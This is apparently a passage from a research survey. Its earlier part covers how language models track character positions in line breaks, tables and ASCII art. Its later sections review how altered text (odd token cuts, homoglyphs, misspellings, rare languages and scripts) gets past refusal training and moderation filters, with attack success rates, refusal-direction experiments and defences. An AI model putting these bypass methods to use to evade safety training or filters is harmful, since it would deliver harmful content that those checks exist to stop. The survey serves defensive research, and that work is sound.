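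Todd and colleagues tested whether a cleaner curve would help by training the model to bring its curve closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where lines should break. This cut the average error to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on line breaks cut it to 4.6. The helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the original model, 93% after the first kind of training and only 73% after the second, so the training that improved line breaks most hardly changed the curve. Transplanting the cleaner curve into the original model also did little, lowering the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. An imprecise curve evidently isn't the main cause of Llama's errors, and both kinds of training must have improved something else.

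In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked the curve as a small model trained on text with a single line width. The curve appeared abruptly, just as the model began placing line breaks accurately. Removing the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape.

### Tables, indentation and strings of equal length

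Breaking lines is one of several tasks in which a model has to track how much room is left. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) starts with requests such as writing a 10-word sentence that ends in "telescope". It identifies three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that read the requested length from the prompt and whose combined output grows as the sentence nears its end.

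The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues showed the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from a prompt whose strings were 10 to 24 characters long. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing mark evidently stores the length of its string, much as a newline stores the width of its line. The two curves these heads compare also have the same form as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

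In ordinary text, Dunefsky and colleagues found the heads active at the ends of aligned cells in text tables, and at the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cryptographic codes of fixed length. They picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so the model probably uses the heads to align tables, but this isn't certain.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used linear probes to look for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. The ranges below cover all three models.

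| Property | Probe accuracy | Dimensions for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98–99.6% | 1 |
| Indentation of code | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Depth of nested brackets | 53–57% | 1 |

At its middle layers, Qwen3 stores table rows along a single dimension, while the Gemma models use three or four. Qwen3's attention heads also rearrange the positions for indentation far more than Gemma's do, although the probes do equally well on both models.

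The table columns in this test are numbered cells, not character positions, and Bassi and Tomar attribute the high accuracy to information in the tokens themselves. A model that has learned that prices are in the third column can identify the column by recognising a price, without locating anything on the page. The bracket score is well above the 9% expected from guessing, but the probe reached 99% on its training examples, so it had mostly memorised them. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that they measured the effect of their interventions on the probes, not on what the models write.

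### Features for eyes

Attackers have drawn forbidden words as ASCII art, which is pictures made of text characters, so it matters for safety whether models can read them. At least some models can recognise parts of such pictures. In Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) describe a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active on the eyes of a face drawn in text. The same feature is active on prose about eyes in several languages and on eyes in SVG, a format that describes an image in code, for instance as a circle with a given size and position.

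The feature depends on what comes before the eyes. It responds to an @ in the place of an eye when the top two lines of a head come first, but not to an @ alone. In SVG code, a circle for the face has to come first. When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the feature stopped responding, because a model of this kind can use only earlier text to interpret a token. The feature was also sensitive to the number of characters in each line of the drawing, which suggests layout plays some part.

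The context can mislead the model too. In an SVG drawing of a dog, an eye feature in the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 also responded to the ears and the nose. When Tarng and colleagues moved the mouth away from the eyes in the code, a mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. In a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code, and no nose feature was active. When they moved the nose after the eyes, a nose feature became active.

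Some features also affect what the model draws. Tarng and colleagues reversed a feature linked to the word "smile" while Sonnet 4.5 was drawing a face, and the face came out frowning. This worked in both SVG and a text drawing.

These results are preliminary, and the introduction to the notes compares them to early experiments that a colleague might describe at a lab meeting. Tarng and colleagues show a few selected drawings, most of them generated by Claude, and don't report how often the features miss an eye or respond to something else. They also haven't worked out how the model recognizes an eye from the characters.

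### Naming what a drawing shows

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often models recognize a drawing. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,526 drawings by human artists, covering 359 subjects from animals to logos. The model chooses what each drawing shows from four options. The wrong options come from the same group as the right one, so if the drawing shows a dog, the other options are also animals. Annotators removed any words in the drawings, since these could give the answer away.

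People find the test easy. Three annotators, each with a sample of 100 drawings, got 100, 98 and 97 right. Models received the drawing as text, as an image of that text, or as both. These are some of their scores in percent, averaged over subjects, where guessing would give 25:

| Model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
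| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3 | 40.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.2 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 |
| CogVLM2 | 24.7 | 67.8 | 66.7 |

GPT-5 scored 55.9% with text, which is about 42% of the way from guessing (25%) to human accuracy (98.3%). With images, it got 86% of the way. Most of the open models scored close to guessing on text. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of these models. Today's models probably do better, since GPT-5 scored 12.5 points higher than GPT-4o on text.

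Models seldom did better with both versions than with the image alone. In Jia and colleagues' full results, five open models did, including the Qwen model in the table, but none of them gained more than three points. Jia and colleagues nevertheless write that every model did worse with both.

Models that take images can fail in a different way, by reading the characters in the picture but missing what they depict. Jia and colleagues found that open models with better scores at reading text in images tended to do worse on the drawings. When they shrank the images until the characters blurred, the small Qwen2.5-VL model improved from 34.8% to 52.3%. Training only the part of the model that processes images raised its score to 75.5%, while training only the language part left it at 36.0%. Adapting the visual part also helped more in the earlier result for pictures of hard-to-read text.

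Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ASCIIBench*, report much higher scores on text. Their benchmark has 5,135 drawings in 752 classes, again with four options. GPT-4o scored 80.3% with text and 82.2% with images, averaged over classes, so the large gap that it showed on *ASCIIEval* almost disappears. For GPT-5 mini the gap remains, at 62.0% and 84.1%. (Luo and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 82.2% as the highest score, but their table gives GPT-5 mini's 84.1%.)

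The higher scores may mean that *ASCIIBench* is easier. Related wrong answers and the removal of words both make *ASCIIEval* harder, and if *ASCIIBench* is less strict about either, that could explain much of the difference. Luo and colleagues report no human score. Jia and colleagues took training examples from the same website, and a person got only 70% of a sample of those right, so some of the website's drawings are probably unclear even to people. *ASCIIEval* is therefore the better guide to how well models read drawings.

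Luo and colleagues also had three GPT models draw pictures and used an image model, CLIP, to check whether drawings of the same subject resembled each other. CLIP could hardly tell the subjects apart. The drawings may have been poor, or CLIP may be bad at recognising text drawings. The paper gives both explanations, in different places.

### Why line counting doesn't make a model good at pictures

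A model can count the characters in a line and still be poor at recognizing text drawings. Llama 3.1 8B uses a curve to do the counting, but barely beats guessing when it has to name a drawing. The 70-billion-parameter version, which has the countdown heads, scored 31.3% on the drawings.

Much of the difference is in how precise the model has to be. If 20 characters are left and the next word needs nine, the model can be off by ten and still decide correctly whether the word fits. In a drawing, an error of one column can spoil the shape. Moving the middle line of the cat five characters to the right would put both eyes outside the head.

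Aligning two lines is even harder, because both counts can be wrong. If each count had an error of 5 characters, as with the early probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the errors were independent, the typical error in the difference would be √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 characters. The average *ASCIIEval* drawing is about 37 characters wide. The 7-character estimate is probably too high for such drawings, because the 5-character error is an average over lines of up to 150 characters, and the features for low counts cover narrower ranges. But a drawing has many lines to align, so it has more chances for error than a line break, which depends on a single count.

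A single token can also cover several columns of a drawing. The token "/\\_" covers three, so the model needs to know the order of the characters inside it, and embeddings encode order less well than they encode which characters are present. Training also teaches models less about drawings than about line breaks. Every line of wrapped text is an example of a correct break, while text drawings are rare, and a model can often predict a drawing's next character from the last few without recognising the picture.

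A model can still recognise some drawings from short, familiar strings and their order. This would explain why models that received text did best on the smallest drawings in *ASCIIEval*, where a few neighbouring characters may be enough to suggest a dog. Models that received images did better on larger drawings, at least up to about 800 characters. The eye features also fit this explanation, because they activate only after the top of a head and respond to ears and noses as well as eyes.

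Training results support the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B scored 28.3% on text before training and 26.2% after training on drawings with their correct answers. It reached 35.7% when Jia and colleagues added GPT-5's explanations of what each part of a drawing shows. They think the model learned to recognise and combine fragments rather than perceive the whole picture.

Jia and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is the tokenizer, which joins characters along a line regardless of the ones above and below. Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks show that a model can learn to recover positions from tokens when doing so helps it predict enough of its training text, so a lack of such text may matter just as much. Training two models on the same large collection of drawings, one with ordinary tokens and one with a separate token for every character, would help settle which matters more.

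## Why safety training can fail on altered text

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a model may answer the same request when its characters look different. *Altered text* is text that someone has swapped, split, misspelled or rearranged so that a person can still read it. The usual explanation for the failure has four steps:

1. The model can recover the meaning of the altered text.
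2. Its safety training used mostly ordinary spelling.
3. Refusal depends on signals inside the network, which altered text may trigger weakly or late.
4. The model therefore understands some harmful requests without refusing them.

Safety training can fail on altered text because what a model learns in pretraining carries over to more kinds of input than what it learns in safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this problem *mismatched generalization*.

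### Does the meaning survive?

Chat models can answer many harmless questions cut into single letters. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested harmful requests, changing how the text was cut into tokens but none of its characters. OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe answers when the requests were cut normally. With random cuts that added 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe answer, and with cuts chosen by a search program, 40.0% did. This method requires feeding token numbers to the model directly, because an ordinary chat service cuts typed text itself.

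A probe trained to sort requests into six topics, such as fraud or weapons, correctly classified 76.2% of normally tokenized requests and 58.7% of attacked ones. Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. The attack therefore removes some information about meaning but leaves much of it.

Models can also read many lookalike characters (homoglyphs). *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could restate 88 to 98% of harmful requests written with them.

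### What safety training covers

For unusual cuts, the second step is true almost by design, since developers run all their training text through the same fixed tokenizer. It is less certain for misspellings. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, point out that the web is full of texting-style spellings, while published safety-training methods typically use standard ones. The leading developers' unpublished data may be different. A better test is to train a model on altered harmful requests, which should help a lot if a lack of such examples was the problem.

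### A weaker refusal signal

Researchers can find a direction for refusal by subtracting one average hidden state from another:

refusal direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing this direction made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety in many languages, summarizes later work as finding that several directions can control refusal, and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, at an earlier token position. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

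Wolf and colleagues trained a second probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last position before the reply, where the refusal signal should be. They trained it on normally cut text and tested it on 63 other harmful requests:

| How the request was cut | Refusal probe says "harmful" | Topic probe is right |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 100% | 76.2% |
| At random, with as many extra tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
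| By the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random cuts weaken both the refusal signal and the topic signal. The attack weakens the refusal signal much more than random cuts do, but it doesn't weaken the topic signal any further, as expected if the argument is right.

To test whether the model could still refuse, Wolf and colleagues took 80 attacked requests that had produced unsafe answers and added the refusal direction to the hidden states. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and only 5.0% of its answers were unsafe. When they added a random direction of the same length instead, 92.5% were still unsafe. The model can evidently still turn the refusal signal into a refusal. But adding the refusal direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests, so the experiment is weaker evidence that a missing signal caused the original failures.

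There is no comparable result for homoglyphs. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect harm in plain requests, and it seemed to work almost perfectly on disguised versions of them. They withdrew the result when they realised that the probe had been trained on the plain versions of the same requests, so it could score well by matching requests instead of detecting harm. On new disguised requests it did worse than on plain text, but they had too few examples to say whether the disguise had damaged the information about harm.

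### Where the word is rebuilt and where refusal forms

If a network rebuilds the ordinary word from its pieces early enough, it should refuse harmful requests as usual. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) removed the internal signal that a request is harmful at one layer at a time to find where refusal depends on it. Removing the signal reduced refusals of harmful requests most at layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B, all in the middle part of the network.

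In Yang and colleagues' tests with letter-by-letter text, Gemma 2 9B rebuilt most words in its early layers, well before layer 20. Llama 3.2 3B worked in two stages, with a sharp rise in rebuilt words only in the middle to late layers. If refusal forms about a third of the way through its layers, as it seems to in Llama 3.1 8B, many words are rebuilt too late to trigger it. Nobody has measured both word rebuilding and refusal in the same model on altered harmful requests.

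Late rebuilding of words probably isn't the whole explanation. One Gemma model rebuilds words early, and the attack that changes how text is cut into tokens still worked on 38.5% of requests to Gemma 3 4B, although that is a different Gemma model. Models also never properly rebuild some words, especially misspelled ones.

Two results suggest that the failure arises in the middle layers. Wolf and colleagues measured how far the hidden state before OLMo's reply moves when the same request is split into tokens at random, relative to the size of the normal state. For harmless requests, the distance was 0.36 at layer 8 and 0.32 at layer 16. For harmful ones, it rose from 0.41 to 0.66, probably because harmful requests pick up a refusal signal between those layers when split normally but often don't when split at random. Aswal and Jaiswal found that hidden states for misspelled text matched those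 for English up to a certain depth and then diverged. Training the model to give the same outputs for both restored its safe behaviour.

### Other languages and scripts

Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, but only 43.9% in the rarest group, which includes Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in that group, so they weren't simply failing to follow instructions.

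The harm signal was usually still present. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time along a direction learned from the common languages. But harmful requests scored lower overall in the rare languages, so fewer reached the level that normally goes with refusal. Adding more of the direction brought many refusals back.

This fits the idea of a weak signal, but it's evidence about unfamiliar languages rather than unfamiliar characters. The common group includes Russian, Chinese and Japanese, and Yoruba uses Latin letters. The result has limits for languages too. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found the clearest separation between harmful and harmless requests in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that directions learned from the languages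 with the weakest refusal didn't reliably control refusal in any language.

*BanglaShield* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of script because it compares Bangla in its own script with Bangla in Latin letters. Six language models, used as classifiers, labelled 47.0% of unsafe requests "safe" in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. The paper tested classification rather than refusal, but a model that misses the harm in a request is probably less likely to refuse it.

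### Why a readable disguise works better

An attack needs the model to read the request and then not refuse it:

chance of harmful compliance = chance of reading the request × chance of not refusing once it is read

These three cases are invented:

| Invented case | Reads the request | Doesn't refuse once it has read it | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Partly readable | 70% | 40% | 28% |
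| Clean | 100% | 3% | 3% |

The partly readable text is the most dangerous, even though the model reads clean text better and refuses unreadable text less often. A benchmark that counted only harmful answers would score the unreadable text as slightly safer than the clean text. But if a later model could read 80% of the unreadable text and still refused only 10% of it, harmful compliance would rise to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

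Aswal and Jaiswal's results for text that mixes Hindi and English roughly follow this pattern. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, then the percentage of answers to the misspelled version that were relevant, excluding refusals.

| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and misspelled | Relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 24 | 50 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 34 | 63 | 95 |
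| Mistral 7B | 68 | 74 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24 | 65 | 55 | 65 |

Misspelling raised the rate of harmful answers by 26 and 29 points in the two models that still answered the question asked. It slightly lowered the rate in the two whose answers often didn't address it, but those two already gave harmful answers to most of the mixed requests, so their rates had less room to rise.

### Measuring comprehension and refusal together

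Most safety tests record only whether a model refused or complied. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) also records whether the model misunderstood the request. Maddula gave 300 harmful requests, each in a plain version and six altered ones, to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table leaves out one mixed alteration and the few unclassifiable answers. Its last column gives harmful answers as a share of harmful and safe answers combined.

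| Text | Harmful | Safe | Misunderstood | Harmful, if understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Emoji added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% | 20.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| Homoglyphs | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% | 18.1% |
| Digits for letters, with emoji | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% | 3.8% |
| Encoded | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% | 0.4% |

Most of the fall in harmful answers in the last two rows happened because the models couldn't read the requests. Plain requests produced 343 harmful answers. When digits replaced letters, the models misunderstood the request in 242 of these cases and gave a safe answer in only 67. One model responded to an encoded request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

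The last column falls, though it should rise if altered text weakens refusal. This is partly because Mistral 7B gave 85% of all the harmful answers and misunderstood nearly all the encoded requests, so the remaining answers come mostly from safer models. Maddula also counts a short refusal as safe even if the model may not have understood the request.

These two problems don't explain everything. In the four models other than Mistral, harmful answers fell from 5.8% for plain text to 0.7% with emoji and 0.9% with invisible characters, although the models understood almost all of these requests. Small alterations can therefore make refusal more likely, so the fourth step of the argument holds only for some models and some alterations.

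Zhang and colleagues show that a high refusal rate can also mislead. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and subtracted the refusal rate for the harmless requests from the rate for the harmful ones. A model that recognises harm should have a large gap. Because tests of this kind usually announce that the text is encoded, they also tried the announcement with plain text. These are the gaps in percentage points:

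| Model | Plain text | Announcement, plain text | Announcement, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

Llama refused 98% of the harmful homoglyph requests but also 99% of the harmless ones, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Most of the gap between its two refusal rates disappeared with the announcement alone, before any characters were changed. In Qwen, the changed characters caused nearly all of the loss. The models could read most of this text, so failure to understand it isn't a good explanation.

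Models don't always refuse harmful requests they understand, even when the input is unaltered. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), assistants that take both images and text refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't.

### Do the scores count useless answers as harmful?

Automatic judges sometimes mark nonsensical answers to altered text as harmful, but this probably explains only part of the attack's measured success. Wolf and colleagues checked 56 answers that their judge, Llama Guard, had labelled unsafe, and found that only 39 were harmful. Most of the rest were off-topic or refusals. If the same share held for the attack on OLMo, the true success rate would be about 40% × 39/56 ≈ 28%, still far above the zero for normally cut requests. The estimate is rough because one person did the labelling, on answers from an earlier version of the test.

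Garbled answers distort the scores more. Llama Guard labeled 73% of them unsafe, compared with 16% of other answers. After one kind of training, Llama 3.2 3B seemed to give unsafe answers to 19.0% of plain harmful requests, but the figure fell to 0.5% when Wolf and colleagues stopped counting garbled answers. Zhang and colleagues' harm judge was even worse, and counted 61 to 70% of answers to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks, so they published no attack success rates.

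Scoring errors can also make a model look more cautious than it is. Zhang and colleagues' refusal judge counted answers as refusals when they only repeated the request or ignored it. Two AI annotators put about half to two thirds of the judge's "refusals" in that group, so some of the apparent caution in the homoglyph results is failure to answer.

Bad scoring exaggerates the problem but doesn't fully account for it. The weakened refusal signal in OLMo doesn't depend on a judge. In Aswal and Jaiswal's tests, nearly all the answers from GPT-4o mini and Llama were relevant, though a relevant answer may not be useful to someone planning harm.

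### Training on altered text

Ordinary safety training helps with altered text but doesn't close the gap with plain text. Zhang and colleagues tested released versions of Tülu 3 from three stages of its training. From the first stage to the last, the difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 points on plain text and from 20 to 46 points on homoglyphs. The difference was therefore 35 points smaller on homoglyphs than on plain text at the first stage, and still 34 points smaller at the last.

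Wolf and colleagues trained directly on recut requests. A frozen copy of the model reads a request cut normally, the model in training reads it cut in unusual ways, and a penalty grows as their predictions diverge. For each token of the answer,

penalty = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the frozen copy's probability for a possible next token, q is the trained model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose, as an invented example, that the copy gives 0.9 to a word that begins a refusal and 0.1 to one that begins an answer, while the trained model gives 0.5 to each. The penalty is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and it falls to zero when the two agree. The method needs no new refusals, because the original model already refuses the normal version.

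| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| Same method, normal cuts only | 32.5% |
| Recut harmless requests only | 31.5% |
| Recut harmless and harmful requests, 1.28 times as many tokens | 16.5% |
| Recut harmless and harmful requests, 3.62 times as many tokens | 2.0% |

The third row best supports the claim about what safety training lacks. Training models to read unusual cuts barely helped until it included harmful requests, and the cuts also had to be drastic. Wolf and colleagues adapted Ghosh and Jyothi's training on varied cuts to a mixture that included harmful requests. Attack success was 12.0% in the best version, compared with 49.0% after training on identical copies.

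Training on both harmless and harmful retokenized requests also protected the model against misspellings, even though the training included none. Eight random character substitutions raised the untrained model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%. With the same substitutions, the rate was zero after training on both kinds of request and 26.5% after training on harmless requests alone.

The training didn't protect against every attack. The success rate of an attack that adds a string of tokens to the end of a request rose from 65.5% to about 82%. Another version of the training, which matches hidden states just before the reply, lowered it to 45.5%. Training also reduced some of the models' abilities. OLMo lost 3 to 5 points on three benchmarks, but Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B each lost over 20 points on a test of following instructions. Llama also refused 19% of safe requests that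 merely sound dangerous, up from 6%.

### Larger models

Larger models lose less accuracy when text is split in unusual ways, so they should be able to read more disguised requests. Whether this makes them more dangerous depends on whether they also get better at refusing. In Maddula's tests, Llama 3.1 8B misunderstood about half as many requests as Llama 3.2 3B (14.2% against 28.1%) and still gave fewer harmful answers (0.5% against 1.4%). Gemma 2 9B understood the most requests of the five models tested and had the highest share of safe answers, at 93.2%. A model can therefore be better at both reading and refusing, but a comparison of five small models from different generations can't establish a trend.

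There is little evidence on stronger systems. Aswal and Jaiswal report that phonetic misspellings also caused an image generator based on Gemini 3 Pro to produce harmful pictures. An image generator may have different safeguards from a chat model, so this result is only weak evidence about how the largest chat models handle altered text.

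## Filters and other defences against altered text

Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can add a *filter*, a rule or separate model that screens the language model's input or output. Altered text can get past a filter for much the same reason that it gets past refusal training, since the filter's makers mostly had ordinary spelling in mind. A filter can also fail because it may read the same text differently from the model it protects.

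### When the filter and the model read differently

Altered text is dangerous when the model can read it but the filter can't. Upgrading the model may increase the amount of such text, even if the filter stays the same.

A filter that runs on every message has to use little compute, so it is often much smaller than the model. It may also have a different tokenizer, which could split an altered word into five rare pieces where the model's tokenizer produces two familiar ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) adds that the filter may have been trained on different data. Giving the filter the model's tokenizer would still leave the differences in size and training data. Screening the reply instead of the request avoids much of the problem, provided the model replies in ordinary spelling.

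*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) gives a simple example of the failure. A RoBERTa-based detector of AI-written text caught every original sample, but only 59% after lookalike characters had replaced some of the letters. The detector works on the same kind of tokens as a safety filter, though it isn't one itself.

The best recent evidence on moderation comes from *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on labelling Chinese posts as hostile, abusive, harmless or too unclear to judge. Each of the 980 posts came in its original form and in altered forms, in which some characters were split into their visible parts or had parts swapped for similar symbols from other scripts. People identified 99.1% of the altered characters even without context.

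| What was altered | Drop in accuracy, in points | Correct decisions that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words that decide the label | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Only the surrounding words | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| Average | 5.0 | 75.7% |

On average, the models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the harmless ones. Altered characters apparently make moderation erratic as well as less accurate. The models reversed 24.3% of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so they must also have corrected many earlier mistakes. If they had labelled about 65% of the original posts correctly, as they did in a smaller, balanced subset, they would have lost about 16 points of accuracy by reversing correct decisions and gained 11 by correcting mistakes.

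Wang and colleagues also had the models write down the characters they saw and the message they recovered, to find where each answer first went wrong. Depending on how strictly the texts were compared, the first error came at reading the characters in 17 to 34% of cases, at recovering the message in 10 to 15%, and at the final judgement in 27 to 39%. The errors in judgement probably have little to do with the disguise, because the models also mislabelled about 35% of unaltered posts in the balanced subset. These were general models instructed to moderate, and companies' dedicated filters may do better or worse.

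### Unicode normalisation and confusable characters

Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same character into one standard form before the text reaches the filter. It uses a table of matching characters that people have already compiled, so the filter doesn't need any information about shapes.

The most thorough standard form is NFKC. Di Cristofaro explains that it first replaces each character that is a variant of another, such as a circled 1 or a double-struck 𝔸, with the plain version. It then joins letters and separate accents into single characters where it can, so e followed by an accent becomes é.

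NFKC leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin a. Matching the two requires the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters, which is based on appearance. The list covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

| Character | After NFKC | In the confusables table |
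|---|---|---|
| Double-struck 𝔸 | A | A |
| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Latin a |
| Greek ο | Greek ο | Latin o |
| Long s (ſ), from old printing | s | f |

The two differ in the last row because a long s means s but looks like an f. A filter that applies NFKC first replaces the long s with s, so it will miss the resemblance to f.

Both methods can damage harmless text. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, which is why some specialists call it "destructive". The confusables table does more damage to text in non-Latin alphabets. Every letter in сахар, the Russian word for sugar, has a Latin lookalike, so replacing them all gives the meaningless "caxap". As paultendo points out, the standard warns that the table is for detecting lookalikes, not for normalising text.

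A more careful filter would look for words that mix alphabets, such as "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters, but not сахар, which is entirely Cyrillic. It could then convert only the suspicious words, and only in its own copy of the text. Di Cristofaro does something similar when preparing texts for linguistic research, using NFKC but storing the original spelling beside the normalised one. Keeping the original also preserves evidence of attempted fraud, which would otherwise be lost when the filter changed the false "pаypаl" to the real name.

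Neither table can correct a misspelling or rejoin a split word. The confusables list also leaves out looser resemblances. *Phonetic and Visual Priors for Decipherment of Informal Romanization* (Ryskina, Gormley and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2020) reports that the list contains no pairs of Arabic and Latin characters, although people who type Arabic on Latin keyboards often choose a digit because it looks like the Arabic letter.

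### Correcting spelling and paraphrasing

A spelling corrector replaces an unknown word with the dictionary word that needs the fewest changes. This assumes that most of the letters are intact and that the intended word is in the dictionary. A corrector could help a model that fails to rebuild misspelled words itself, as Llama 2 often did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. But it may also turn the surname Smyth into Smith, or break a program by changing a variable's name. There is little recent evidence on how much correction improves the safety of chat models.

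A paraphrasing defence uses a second language model to rewrite the whole request in ordinary words. If that model can read the altered text, the main model receives a plain request that it has learned to refuse. The paraphraser therefore needs at least as much knowledge of the characters inside tokens as the model it protects.

The main measurements are from 2023 and concern a different attack, a string of nonsense that a search program adds to a harmful request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had ChatGPT paraphrase the attacked requests before three older models received them. These are the percentages of requests for which the attack succeeded:

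| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca 7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's advantage, but it can't make a model refuse requests it would have answered without the attack. Alpaca answered 95% of the plain requests. With paraphrasing the rate was 88%, and this small improvement came from cases where ChatGPT refused to paraphrase.

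When ChatGPT paraphrased harmless instructions, the quality of answers fell by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. Sometimes ChatGPT answered the instruction instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) also objects that defences using a second model need extra computing and that the second model must be defended too. Jain and colleagues demonstrated the second problem by finding an input that made one paraphraser repeat an attack string exactly.

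### Cutting the text differently

If an attack depends on a particular sequence of tokens, splitting the same text into different tokens might break it. Jain and colleagues tested this by randomly skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on a third model, Falcon. Vicuna also answered 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%. Ordinary answers got worse as well, with Vicuna's win rate against a reference model falling from 54% to 48%.

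These results fit the later finding that unusual cuts weaken the refusal signal. Random cutting, when used as a defence, can therefore weaken that signal, as the attack on OLMo did deliberately.

The effect of splitting tokens at random is also hard to predict. Wolf and colleagues took 20 sentences and tried all 526 ways of splitting one of their tokens in two, measuring how each split changed the probability that OLMo gave to a chosen continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about 10%, and the worst lowered it by about 98%, but 39% of the splits raised it. A random split may therefore leave an attack intact or make a harmless question much harder for the model to understand.

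Attacks that change only how the text is split into tokens have a simpler remedy. A service that receives token numbers can turn them back into text and run its normal tokenizer, which removes the unusual splits. This doesn't help when the characters themselves have changed.

### Filters for improbable text

Altered text looks strange to a language model, and a filter can measure how strange. The usual measure is *perplexity*. For a text of n tokens,

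perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token, based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, and if every token had 0.001 it would be 1,000. The filter blocks anything above a chosen limit. It needs no knowledge of letters, only a model that has seen enough ordinary text.

Jain and colleagues set the limit just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in their test set. The filter caught almost all the nonsense strings, but it also blocked 6.3% of harmless instructions. A version that checked ten tokens at a time blocked 8.9%. The researchers considered it unacceptable to block about one in ten ordinary requests.

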